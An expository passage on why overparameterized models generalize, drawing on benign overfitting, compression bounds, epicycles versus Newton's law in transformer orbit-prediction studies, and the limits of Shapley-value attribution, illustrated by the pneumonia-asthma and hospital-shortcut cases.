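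Yu and colleagues also proved that for any fixed network width, there are problems with more input coordinates than that width for which no perfect fit of that width generalizes, however many examples it has. If the first layer has fewer units than the input has coordinates, the input can change in at least one direction without affecting the output. Such a network can still memorize a finite table, but it can't match a target that depends on every direction. With enough data and many more parameters, they could efficiently construct memorizing networks that generalize.

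### Fitting the noise without much harm

If some labels are wrong, a perfect fit reproduces the mistakes. *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* (2024) shows that if someone collects fresh labels for exactly the same inputs, any perfect fit has twice the average squared error of the true rule, because the noise in the old labels adds to the noise in the new ones. But most new inputs differ from the training inputs, and between the training points some perfect fits predict much better than others.

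In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out when the minimum-norm fit can match noisy training data exactly and still predict almost as well as possible. They call this *benign overfitting*.

Suppose there are 100 examples, each with one important feature that varies by about 1 and 10,000 irrelevant features that each vary randomly by about 0.01. The labels contain errors of about 1. The minimum-norm fit uses the important feature for the trend, because even a modest weight on it has a large effect. It fits the label errors with small weights on the 10,000 irrelevant features. In a new example, the irrelevant features have new random values, so their contributions mostly cancel and typically shift the prediction by only about 0.1.

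In general, the noise adds an expected squared error of roughly

σ² × (k/n + n/R),

where σ² is the variance of the noise, n is the number of examples and k is the number of important directions in the data. R measures how many unimportant directions there are to hide the noise in. It is the square of the sum of their variances, divided by the sum of the squared variances. If all the variances are equal, R is simply the number of unimportant directions. In the example, the formula gives 1/100 + 100/10,000 = 0.02, which is small compared with the unavoidable error of 1. With only 200 irrelevant features, the second term would be 0.5.

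The unimportant directions must also have a small total variance compared with n, or the fit would attribute part of the trend to them. Bartlett and colleagues proved that the formula is both an upper and a lower bound, up to constant factors, so overfitting harms prediction when these conditions fail.

The conditions for benign overfitting fail quite easily. If there are infinitely many directions and the variance of the k-th is proportional to 1/k^α, overfitting isn't benign for any α. At α = 1, it can be benign only if the variance has an extra logarithmic factor. The conditions are much easier to meet if the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples. For other norms, *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* shows that whether overfitting is benign can also depend on whether the inputs follow a bell curve.

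A method based on nearest neighbors needs much weaker conditions. The voting method behind Stone's theorem approaches the lowest possible error but doesn't fit the data perfectly. The plain lookup table does, but its error can end up at nearly twice the lowest possible. If one label in ten is wrong, its error settles at 18% instead of 10%. *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (Belkin, Hsu and Mitra, 2018) showed that one method can both fit the data perfectly and approach the lowest possible error. It takes a weighted average of the neighbors' labels, in which a neighbor's weight grows without limit as its distance shrinks to zero. At a stored point, that point's own label overrides all the others, so the fit is perfect.

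For example, suppose the stored points are the whole numbers from 1 to 9, and the right label is 0 everywhere, but the point 5 has the wrong label 1. Each label's weight is one divided by its point's distance from the new point, and the prediction is the weighted average rounded to 0 or 1. At 5.01, the wrong label's weight is 100 and the other eight total about 4, so the prediction is wrong. At 5.3, the wrong label's weight is 3.3 and the others total 4.4, so the prediction is right. The error extends less than a quarter of a unit on either side of the wrong point, compared with half a unit for the plain lookup table. With more data, the average can include more neighbors, and the spikes around wrong labels become narrower.

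Belkin, Hsu and Mitra proved that with suitable weights, the method approaches the lowest possible error in any number of dimensions. With more data, the spikes take up less and less space in total, but some still lie close to almost any input. The paper suggests that this may explain *adversarial examples*, pictures that a network misclassifies after a change too small for people to notice. Random testing would rarely hit a spike, but someone searching for one could find it.

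### Why deep networks choose good fits

Gradient descent from zero follows a known rule in linear regression, but nobody has found an equally simple rule for deep networks. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) reports that researchers believe double descent results from a preference built into training, but that working out what the preferred fits have in common is a "challenging puzzle". Roi Livni of Tel Aviv University told Communications of the ACM that attempts to describe a preference for smooth solutions had failed, and that what researchers are looking for might be very hard to find or might not exist.

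The linear results also assume the features are fixed in advance. In the same article, Boaz Barak of Harvard points out that neural networks learn their features from the data.

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that decades-old mathematics already covers most of this. He recommends a flexible model with a *soft inductive bias*, which prefers some solutions without excluding any. His main example is a high-degree polynomial with a heavier penalty on higher powers.

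This works on the taxi receipts. Let the penalty be the sum of the squared coefficients, weighted by 1 for the constant, 2 for x, 4 for x² and 8 for x³. The true tariff, 3 + 2x, has a penalty of 17. Adding (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), which predicts €17 for a 4-kilometer ride, raises the penalty to 499. Of the cubics that fit all three receipts, the one with the smallest penalty predicts €10.64 for that ride, close to the correct €11. The same kind of model can also fit pure noise. Wilson also reproduced the experiment with partly random labels using a *Gaussian process*, a method that predicts from the similarity between inputs. It fitted every label and still predicted reasonably well.

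His mathematical argument relies on a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

test error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

Here P is the weight that the learner gave to the chosen rule before seeing the data. If each additional bit of description halves the weight, ln(1/P) is about 0.69 times the rule's description length in bits. If a network fits all 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and software can compress it to 5,700 bits, its test error is below 20% with 95% confidence. A network that fits random labels can't be compressed nearly as far, because the labels alone take up about 166,000 bits. Its bound is above 100%, so it correctly provides no guarantee.

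Zhang and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found a precise sense in which such enormous networks are simple. Wilson answers that compressed size provides one. The bound requires compressing a network that may have over a million parameters to 5,700 bits, which is less than a kilobyte. But Wilson reports that a refined version has guaranteed an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

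Zhang and colleagues and Wilson disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Zhang and colleagues were right that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity can't explain the results, and Wilson is right that other measures can distinguish the two kinds of fit. But his bound applies after training, to a network that has turned out to be compressible. It doesn't explain why training finds such networks, and Wilson says why larger networks seem more strongly biased toward compressible solutions remains an open question. Simple solutions may occupy more of the parameter space. He cites an experiment in which researchers picked parameters at random until a set fit the data, and the resulting networks generalized about as well as trained ones. This suggests that much of the bias comes from the architecture, not from gradient descent.

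Some researchers make the bolder claim that training amounts to an efficient search for programs. In their view, a network generalizes when it has assembled a procedure from simple, reusable steps. The best evidence comes from tracing the steps inside trained networks. In an Inception network, Chris Olah and colleagues (2020) found units that detect dog heads by combining the outputs of units for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. The same edge detectors helped the network recognize many different objects. A small network trained to add remainders switched from memorizing to a trigonometric method.

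The hypothesis faces several difficulties. Nobody has defined what it means for a set of parameters to implement one program and not another, which is hard to do because parameters change smoothly and programs don't. Searching for short programs generally takes exponential time, so supporters must explain how gradient descent avoids this. Parity is a counterexample to any simple version of the hypothesis, because a very short program computes it and training still fails to find that program. Supporters can reply that training finds only programs it can build up gradually, with each step reducing the error, but they would have to say which programs those are. The minimum-norm fit to MNIST also shows that a model can generalize well without assembling any such program. Researchers have so far traced only a small part of what large language models do.

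In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) expect the explanation to look more like physics. They propose a "learning mechanics" that would predict averages and overall trends in training, much as physics predicts the pressure of a gas without following every molecule. As evidence that such a theory is emerging, they cite simplified networks whose training can be solved exactly, results for infinitely wide or deep networks, and simple empirical laws, such as those relating a network's performance to its size. They also cite progress in understanding training settings, and behavior that recurs across very different networks.

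Supporters of this research program call the present understanding "primitive" and say that theory plays little part in the daily practice of deep learning. They also expect a theory of realistic networks to fail in many small or handcrafted cases.

In practice, the best way to tell whether a perfect fit predicts well is still to test it on examples kept out of the training data. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite, then at Google Brain, told Communications of the ACM that such a test is precise but explains almost nothing. The test also covers only inputs that resemble the training data.

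## Predicting planetary orbits without the law of gravity

For well over a thousand years, astronomers predicted where the planets would appear in the sky without knowing the law of gravity. They tested their methods against later observations, much as engineers test a network on examples it hasn't seen.

From Earth, Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars, but about every two years it stops, moves westward for a couple of months, then turns east again. Greek astronomers reproduced this with two circles. The planet goes around a small circle, the *epicycle*, whose center goes around a larger circle, the *deferent*. On the inner side of the epicycle, the planet's motion around the small circle is opposite to the center's motion, and if it is fast enough, the planet appears to reverse.

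### Circles on circles

Hanson (1960), in *The Mathematical Power of Epicyclical Astronomy*, proved that for any continuous closed path of finite length and any tolerance ε, some finite number of epicycles keeps a point within ε of the right position at every moment. Epicycles could trace a square, with wiggles too small to see. Hanson was arguing against historians who blamed the failure of Greek astronomy on weak mathematics.

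The proof treats points as complex numbers. The number x + iy is the point x units east and y units north of the origin, and e^(iθ) is the point one unit from the origin at angle θ. A planet on a circle of radius a has the position a·e^(ikt) at time t, where k sets the speed and is negative for clockwise motion. If the center of that circle moves around another circle, the two positions add up. A stack of epicycles is therefore a sum of such terms, called a *Fourier series*. Mathematicians already knew that these sums can approximate any path of this kind. Hanson's result is in effect a universal approximation theorem with circles in place of network units.

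Circles can also reproduce a table. Suppose an astronomer sees a planet at 2, i, 0 and −i at times t = 0, 1, 2 and 3. This formula matches all four positions exactly:

z(t) = 0.5 + e^(iπt/2) + 0.5e^(iπt)

The first term puts the center half a unit east of the origin. The second is a circle of radius 1 that makes a quarter turn per step, and the third is an epicycle of radius 0.5 that makes a half turn per step.

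- At t = 0, the sum is 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.
- At t = 1, it is 0.5 + i − 0.5 = i.
- At t = 2, it is 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.
- At t = 3, it is 0.5 − i − 0.5 = −i.

The astronomer could have fitted any other four positions just as easily by adding a circle that makes three quarter turns per step. There are then four coefficients to choose and four equations to satisfy, and the equations always have exactly one solution. For the positions above, the extra circle has radius zero. If the last position were 1 instead of −i, the four coefficients would be (3 + i)/4, (3 + i)/4, (1 − i)/4 and (1 − i)/4.

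As with the taxi receipts, other formulas fit the same data. A circle that makes five quarter turns per step ends every step in the same place as one that makes a single quarter turn. Halfway through the first step, the original formula puts the planet at about 1.21 + 1.21i, while the version with the faster circle puts it at about −0.21 − 0.21i. Both formulas put the planet back at 2 at t = 4, wherever the real planet is, because all their circles complete a whole number of turns in four steps.

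The popular story that ancient astronomers kept adding circles as their predictions failed is mostly a legend, and the unlimited stack of circles comes from modern mathematics. Krishnan (2025), in *Epicycles All The Way Down*, applies the story to today's language models, which he compares to an astronomy that goes on "adding epicycles upon epicycles" without reaching the inverse-square law. According to Neugebauer's *Mathematical Methods in Ancient Astronomy*, the main source for ancient astronomy is Ptolemy, who worked in the second century. Ptolemy gave each planet one epicycle and improved the fit by other means, such as moving the center of the deferent away from the Earth. MathPages' *Eccentrics, Deferents, Epicycles, and Equants* notes that even the sun's yearly motion needed an off-center circle. Historians who examined medieval planetary tables found Ptolemy's scheme still in use,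 with no sign of dozens of circles per planet. Copernicus added only a few small epicycles.

### What a law of force adds

Two methods can predict the same positions in the sky but differ in what else they can be used to calculate. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) compares two machines that predict where Mars appears from Earth. One fits curves directly to the observed angles. The other works out where Earth and Mars are on their orbits around the sun, then calculates the angles from those positions. Only the second could be adapted to predict where Mars would appear from Venus, because the first doesn't represent positions in space.

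The second machine uses Johannes Kepler's discovery that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Epicycles can also trace a perfect ellipse, using two circles that turn at the same rate in opposite directions. But the planet then moves along the ellipse at the wrong speeds, so matching a real orbit takes more circles. The blog post *Teaching and Fourier Series* (2022) concludes that there's "nothing so very wrong with epicycles", but that Kepler's formula is much more compact.

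Isaac Newton's law of gravitation is shorter still, and it covers more. The force between a star and a planet is

F = G·m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Kepler's ellipses follow from this law, and so do answers about situations nobody has observed. If the sun were four times as massive, for example, a planet on a circular orbit at Earth's distance would go around in six months instead of a year. An ellipse or a set of epicycles fitted to the Earth's motion doesn't include the sun's mass, so there is nothing in it to change.

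The law also applies to new bodies. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from its predicted path, and astronomers used the law to calculate where an unknown planet would have to be to cause this. They found Neptune close to that spot. A few more epicycles could have reproduced the deviation in Uranus's orbit just as well, but astronomers couldn't have used them to work out where Neptune was.

### Ten million simulated solar systems

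In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law of gravity. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets orbiting a star with 0.5 to 5 times the sun's mass. They left out the gravitational pull between planets, which is tiny compared with the star's. They turned each system into a sequence of 1,000 positions, recorded either a week or six months apart.

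They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometers wide, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next bin, as a language model predicts the next word. Its predictions for solar systems outside the training data had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousand times smaller than the error from assuming that the planets hadn't moved.

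To find out what these predictions were based on, Vafa and colleagues developed an *inductive bias probe*, which uses *fine-tuning*, or training an existing model a little further on a new task. When there is little data for the new task, the model's predictions on other examples show how it tends to generalize. In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's future depends only on its current *state*, which consists of the two masses, the relative position and the relative velocity. The researchers made 100 small datasets, each with 100 examples labeled using a different simple function of the state, and fine-tuned a copy of the transformer on each. If the transformer organized orbits by state, each copy should have made nearly the same prediction for two moments with nearly the same state. Often the copies didn't, and they made similar predictions for moments with very different states.

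The researchers then fine-tuned the transformer to predict force itself. On our own solar system, with 1% of the true forces as training data, its predictions were poor. They also fine-tuned it on thousands of other systems to predict the strength of the force, and ran a *symbolic regression*, a search for a short formula that matches a set of numbers. On five samples of its predictions, the search returned five formulas:

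| Sample | Force proportional to |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^(m₂))) |

None resembles m₁m₂/r², and three of them don't include the distance at all.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The formulas may not support that conclusion. All five samples came from the same pool of test systems and the same fine-tuned model, so the search may have found five bad descriptions of one irregular function, though that function wasn't Newton's law either.

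For comparison, the researchers gave the true states to a simple method that predicts the force by looking up the two most similar stored examples. The search recovered the correct law from this method's predictions for all five samples, so the task was possible with the right inputs. But the method is a lookup table, so recovering the law from a model's predictions doesn't prove that the model contains the law.

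Three large language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) did poorly on a smaller version of the test. The researchers gave them a planet's positions at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of those moments, and asked for the missing values. The models weren't told that these values were forces, so although models like these can state Newton's law when asked, they had to recognize that it applied here.

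An experiment with the board game Othello suggests why networks that predict well can still miss so much. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict the next move, and nearly all the predicted moves were legal. They then fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board. When it got the board wrong, the board it produced often allowed the same legal moves as the real one. Training a network only to predict moves does little to make it distinguish boards that allow the same moves. Similarly, a network can predict a planet's positions without computing the force if it can continue the curve of the orbit.

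### Whether the test was fair

The probe tested for some information that the training data barely contained. A planet's orbit around a much heavier star hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so no model could learn m₁ from most of these orbits. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this. In the symbolic regression experiment, the fine-tuning data included two force values from each test system, so the masses were accounted for and only the distance changed. They also trained a transformer on 10 million pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. For this transformer, symbolic regression returned m₁/e^r. Between 10 and 20 times the Earth's distance from the sun, Newton's force falls to a quarter of its value, while the force given by this formula falls to about 1/22,000.

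A more serious objection is that fine-tuning may have destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size but left its parameters unchanged. They trained only a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the numbers inside the network, to predict the force. On 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 after full fine-tuning. A linear probe on the raw positions reached 0.45, so the network's own processing accounted for part of the 0.91.

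Internò and colleagues found that fine-tuning had weakened the network's representation of speed and distance. They blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass as the sun. This criticism applies to the test on our own solar system, but less so to the five formulas, because they came from a model fine-tuned on systems with many different stars.

Internò and colleagues' evidence for Newton's law is also incomplete. The linear probe's predictions were off by about 25% on average. Symbolic regression on those predictions returned 1/r² plus a leftover term, which they treat as noise. Without that term, the formula has the right dependence on distance but includes neither mass. A law of force should also work for a star four times as heavy, and this formula would give the wrong answer.

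Finding a quantity inside a network doesn't show that the network uses it, either. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) examined networks that predict video of a swinging pendulum. Even in untrained networks with random parameters, some polynomial function of the internal numbers had a correlation of up to 0.908 with the pendulum's energy. (Polynomials are more flexible than a linear probe, so this figure isn't directly comparable with 0.91.) The researchers therefore looked in trained networks for a quantity that the network keeps nearly constant, as a frictionless pendulum keeps its energy. Correcting small drifts in this quantity improved predictions 50 steps ahead in every network trained on a frictionless pendulum, while random corrections of the same size usually made them worse. This is better evidence because it shows that the quantity affects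 the predictions. The same kind of test could show whether the orbit transformers use the force that the linear probe finds.

Vafa and colleagues had already pointed out this weakness of linear probes. People also use models like theirs by adapting them to new tasks, so what the models retain afterward matters in practice. If Internò and colleagues are right, the transformer did contain a rough version of the force, but would have lost it when fine-tuned in the usual way.

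### Two past positions or a hundred

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) suspected that the transformer's design was at fault, rather than the test, and they started with the bins. Before training, the network has no information about which bins are next to each other, so it can represent two nearly identical positions as if they were unrelated. Training had only partly fixed this in the transformer that Vafa and colleagues had released. A circular orbit came out as four blurry clouds, which makes it hard to calculate a distance, let alone its square.

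Using plain coordinates instead of bins avoids the problem, but small errors then build up from one prediction to the next until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from errors. With the right amount of noise, it predicted orbits better than the version with bins at every dataset size they tried.

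But the network still hadn't converged on Newton's law. With the last 100 positions as input, linear probes recovered the measurements of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, and the force less well, at about 0.9. The network seemed to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue it, as Kepler might have done. When the researchers limited its input to the last two positions, the R² rose to about 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse.

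The reason lies in how Newton's laws determine the next position. If the time step Δt is short,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

Suppose a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 is at (1, 0) and was at (0.9801, −0.1987) one time step earlier, with Δt = 0.2 and units in which the acceleration at this distance is 1. Without acceleration, it would continue in a straight line to (1.0199, 0.1987). The star's pull shifts it toward the center by Δt² = 0.04, to (0.9799, 0.1987), which is close to the true position of (0.9801, 0.1987). The two past positions provide everything in this calculation except the acceleration, so a network given only those positions has to compute the acceleration, which is the force per unit of mass.

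This is good evidence that a general-purpose transformer can learn to calculate a gravitational force. It doesn't yet show that the network can handle changed conditions, because every orbit in this dataset had a star of the same mass. The network also can't work out the star's mass from two positions, because the mass only affects how the path bends, and measuring a bend takes a third position. So limiting the network to two positions pushes it toward Newton's force but would also prevent it from adjusting to a heavier star, unless someone supplied the mass as an extra input. Liu and colleagues speculate that Newtonian networks will cope better with unfamiliar situations. They also chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's laws, and someone studying an unknown system wouldn't have that knowledge to guide them.

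The network given 100 positions also predicted orbits more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two points. Anyone who chose the network with the lowest prediction error would therefore have chosen the one that fits ellipses.

Other designs build in more physics. In a *graph neural network* for orbits, each body is a node, and the network calculates a "message" between each pair of bodies that serves as a force. *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) reports that if the messages have few components, symbolic regression can turn them into a readable law, and cites 2023 work on the solar system by Lemos and others. According to Vafa and colleagues, that work recovered Newton's law of gravitation, but its network had Newton's laws of motion built in. Such a network can also accommodate a new planet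 easily, because its designers built in the assumption that forces act between pairs, and the same message function applies to every pair.

### When prediction is enough

Physicists don't always insist on an explanation either. Newton gave a formula for gravity but declined to guess at its cause, and the formula was still useful for centuries. Hanson points out that the moon moves on something like an epicycle, since it circles the Earth while the Earth circles the sun, and he considers the ancient technique of using epicycles "not dispensable even today".

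Tide tables are an everyday example. Forecasters add up waves whose frequencies come from the motions of the moon and the sun. They fit the height of each wave to past measurements at the harbor, rather than calculating it from the forces on the water and the shape of the coast. The result is close to a set of epicycles, and sailors rely on it. But if engineers deepen the harbor, the old wave heights may no longer be right, and the forecasters have to measure the tides again.

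## Two features that always agree, and which of them produced the output

A model can predict well without anyone knowing which parts of the input it uses. Suppose the tenant moves to a flat with only two switches and finds a log of the lamp's brightness, from 0 (dark) to 1 (full). Whoever kept the log always moved both switches together, and the brightness was 1 when both were up and 0 when both were down.

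Let x₁ be 1 if switch 1 is up and 0 if it's down, and likewise x₂ for switch 2. Three models fit the log perfectly:

- brightness = x₁
- brightness = x₂
- brightness = (x₁ + x₂)/2

The first model uses only switch 1, the second uses only switch 2, and the third uses both equally. As long as the switches always move together, we can't tell the models apart with a longer log or a test on entries kept out of training. Their predictions differ only when one switch is up and the other is down. With switch 1 up and switch 2 down, the input (1, 0), they predict 1, 0 and 0.5.

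Gradient descent from zero converges to the minimum-norm fit. Here that is the third model, whose squared weights sum to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, compared with 1 for a model that uses only one switch. As with the shopper's pears, the result depends on the units. If the log recorded switch 2 as 0 or 10 instead of 0 or 1, switch 2 would contribute about 99% of the output.

### Three questions about features

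"Which feature matters?" can mean at least three things.

1. What would change this model's output for this input?
2. What does the model rely on in general?
3. What in the world causes the label?

Anyone who has the model can answer the first question by running it on altered inputs, without looking inside it. If the tenant's model predicts 1 for both (1, 1) and (1, 0), lowering switch 2 doesn't change its prediction.

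The second question takes more runs to answer, because a feature can matter for some inputs and not for others. For example, a model that has learned that taxi fares stop rising at €50 relies on distance for every short ride, but adding a kilometer to a 30-kilometer ride doesn't change its prediction. In a linear model, the same change in a feature changes the prediction by the same amount for every input, so the first two questions have the same answer. Räz (2024) lists this in *ML interpretability* among the properties that make linear models easy to understand.

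To answer the third question, the tenant has to go to the panel and flip one switch. The log would be the same whether only switch 1 is wired to the lamp, the lamp has two bulbs with a switch each, or the current has to pass through both switches. So she can't learn which is true from a model that merely fits the log.

A proof that some perfect fit exists answers none of the three. It doesn't give her a specific model to run. If she builds one with the 2n + d construction, she picks the multipliers for the features herself, almost at random, and so decides which switch the output is attributed to.

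Räz makes a similar distinction between understanding a model and understanding something about the world with its help. Even with a linear model whose weights anyone can read, a person can understand the model without understanding what it describes. Lipton (2018) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes features such as old age.

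Suppose a vaccine halves everyone's risk of flu. Of 1,000 old people, 900 get the vaccine, and 10% of them catch flu, compared with 20% of the other 100. Of 1,000 young people, 100 get the vaccine, and 1% of them catch flu, compared with 2% of the other 900. Overall, 9.1% of vaccinated people and 3.8% of unvaccinated people catch flu. A model whose only input is vaccination status will give vaccination a positive weight and correctly predict that vaccinated people catch flu more often. But anyone who reads the weight as the effect of the vaccine will conclude that it is harmful.

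### Dividing the credit

Feature attribution methods divide the credit for one output among the input features. One of the most popular uses a method from game theory that Lloyd Shapley developed in the 1950s for sharing a payout among players who earned it together. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) describes the features as the players and the prediction as the payout.

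The method needs a *baseline*, an input that stands for the absence of information. For any set S of features, let v(S) be the model's output when the features in S have their actual values and all the others have their baseline values. With d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The formula amounts to switching the features from baseline to actual values one at a time, noting how much the output changes when feature i's turn comes, and averaging over all possible orders.

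With two features there are two orders. Take the input (1, 1), the baseline (0, 0) and the model x₁. In either order, switch 1 raises the output from 0 to 1 and switch 2 adds nothing, so the Shapley values are 1 and 0. The table shows the results for all three models and for two others that also fit the log.

| Model | Output at (1, 0) | Output at (0, 1) | Shapley values at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
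| x₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 1 only if both switches are up | 0 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 1 if at least one switch is up | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Shapley values distinguish the first three models. But the last three receive the same values, even though lowering one switch halves the brightness in the first of those three, turns the lamp off in the second and changes nothing in the third.

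XOR is a worse case, because at (1, 1) both features get a Shapley value of zero even though changing either one alone would change the output. Starting from (0, 0), whichever feature changes first raises the output from 0 to 1, and whichever changes second lowers it back to 0. Each feature therefore adds 1 in one order and −1 in the other, which averages to zero.

The zeros follow from the requirement that Shapley values add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output, which here is 0 − 0. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proved that only one method in a broad class of attribution methods satisfies three desirable properties, and they based their widely used tool SHAP on it. According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), the properties are local accuracy (the values add up correctly), missingness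 (an absent feature gets no credit) and consistency (if a feature comes to contribute more, its value doesn't fall). None of them requires that a feature with a value of zero have no effect.

The values also change with the baseline. If the baseline for XOR is (0, 1) instead of (0, 0), the values at (1, 1) are −1 and 0. If the baseline is the average over all four inputs, they are −0.25 and −0.25. Each result correctly explains why the output differs from the baseline output, but someone has to choose the baseline.

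Another difficulty is the number of model runs. Two features require four runs, one for each subset of the features, and d features require 2^d. For the 46 features in one well-known set of pneumonia records, that's about 70 trillion. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* notes that computing the values exactly is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, so SHAP uses approximations. These assume that the features are independent, but the tenant's two switches always agree, so they are completely dependent.

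When features are correlated, every way of leaving one out has a drawback. To find what switch 1 contributes alone, the formula above requires running the model on (1, 0), but the log contains no such entry, so the fit doesn't constrain the model's output there. An alternative is to fill in the missing feature with values that appeared with the known ones in the data. Suppose the lamp was on in half the entries, and the model is x₁. Knowing that switch 2 is up implies that switch 1 is up, so either switch alone raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1. The two switches then share the credit equally, at 0.25 each, even though the model ignores switch 2.

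A third option is to train a new model on every subset of the features and see how well each model predicts. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) describes this method, called Shapley regression values, as a way to handle features that carry overlapping information. The two switches would again share the credit equally, because a learner that has one doesn't need the other. This is a sensible measure of how useful each column of the log is to a learner, but it doesn't describe any single model.

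### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals would admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method based on a weighted sum. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case, here a patient who died, above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.)

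The researchers decided that the networks were too risky to use on patients. Another model in the project consisted of readable rules, and one was that patients with asthma had a *lower* risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, but AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* explains that these patients were at lower risk only because they received fast, aggressive treatment. Hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than in the general population. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to send home, it would have taken away the treatment that kept their risk low.

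A test on held-out patients couldn't have revealed this, because those patients had received the same care. The rule correctly described what the model relied on, but it was wrong about what asthma does to a pneumonia patient.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, and they knew of ways to repair this. They worried about what else the networks might have learned. Pregnant patients, for example, might also have received extra care and therefore seemed to be at low risk. The project used logistic regression instead. That model had learned the same pattern about asthma, but the researchers could correct it by changing a single weight.

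In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. It covers 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died. Their model adds up one curve per feature and a few terms for pairs of features, so a doctor can look at each part separately. It learned the asthma pattern again and also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, perhaps for similar reasons. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 to 0.849 for two methods that are harder to interpret.

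Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma term from the finished model or having an expert redraw it. For neural networks, the repairs they mention include removing asthma from the data and retraining. Retraining may be less reliable. If someone deletes switch 1 from the tenant's log and retrains, the new model uses switch 2 and makes the same predictions. Similarly, the pneumonia records include wheezing and chronic lung disease, which a retrained model could partly use in place of asthma.

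### Recognizing the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained convolutional networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. A network trained on X-rays from both institutions had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

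Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai X-rays (34.2%) than in those from the NIH (1.2%). About 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, compared with about 20% of the others. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH X-ray has an AUC of 0.861. A network could easily use this rule, since Zech and colleagues trained another network to recognize the hospital, and it was right for over 99.9% of the X-rays from both places.

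The joint network's scores at each institution also suggest that it relied on recognizing the hospital. That doesn't help within a single hospital, where the AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Zech and colleagues also built training sets in which they controlled how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When it was equally common at both, the network did about as well on pictures from Indiana as on new pictures from the hospitals it was trained on. When it was roughly ten times as common at one of them, the network improved on pictures from those two hospitals but not on pictures from Indiana.

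This experiment is stronger evidence than the first comparison because the researchers changed the suspected cause and observed the effect. The Indiana pictures included only 39 pneumonia cases, so the 0.815 is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885). The researchers also couldn't rule out that other differences between the hospitals contributed.

### Fifty networks with the same score

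Using the hospital improved predictions on the training hospitals, whereas either switch predicts the tenant's log equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) distinguish these two situations in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind.

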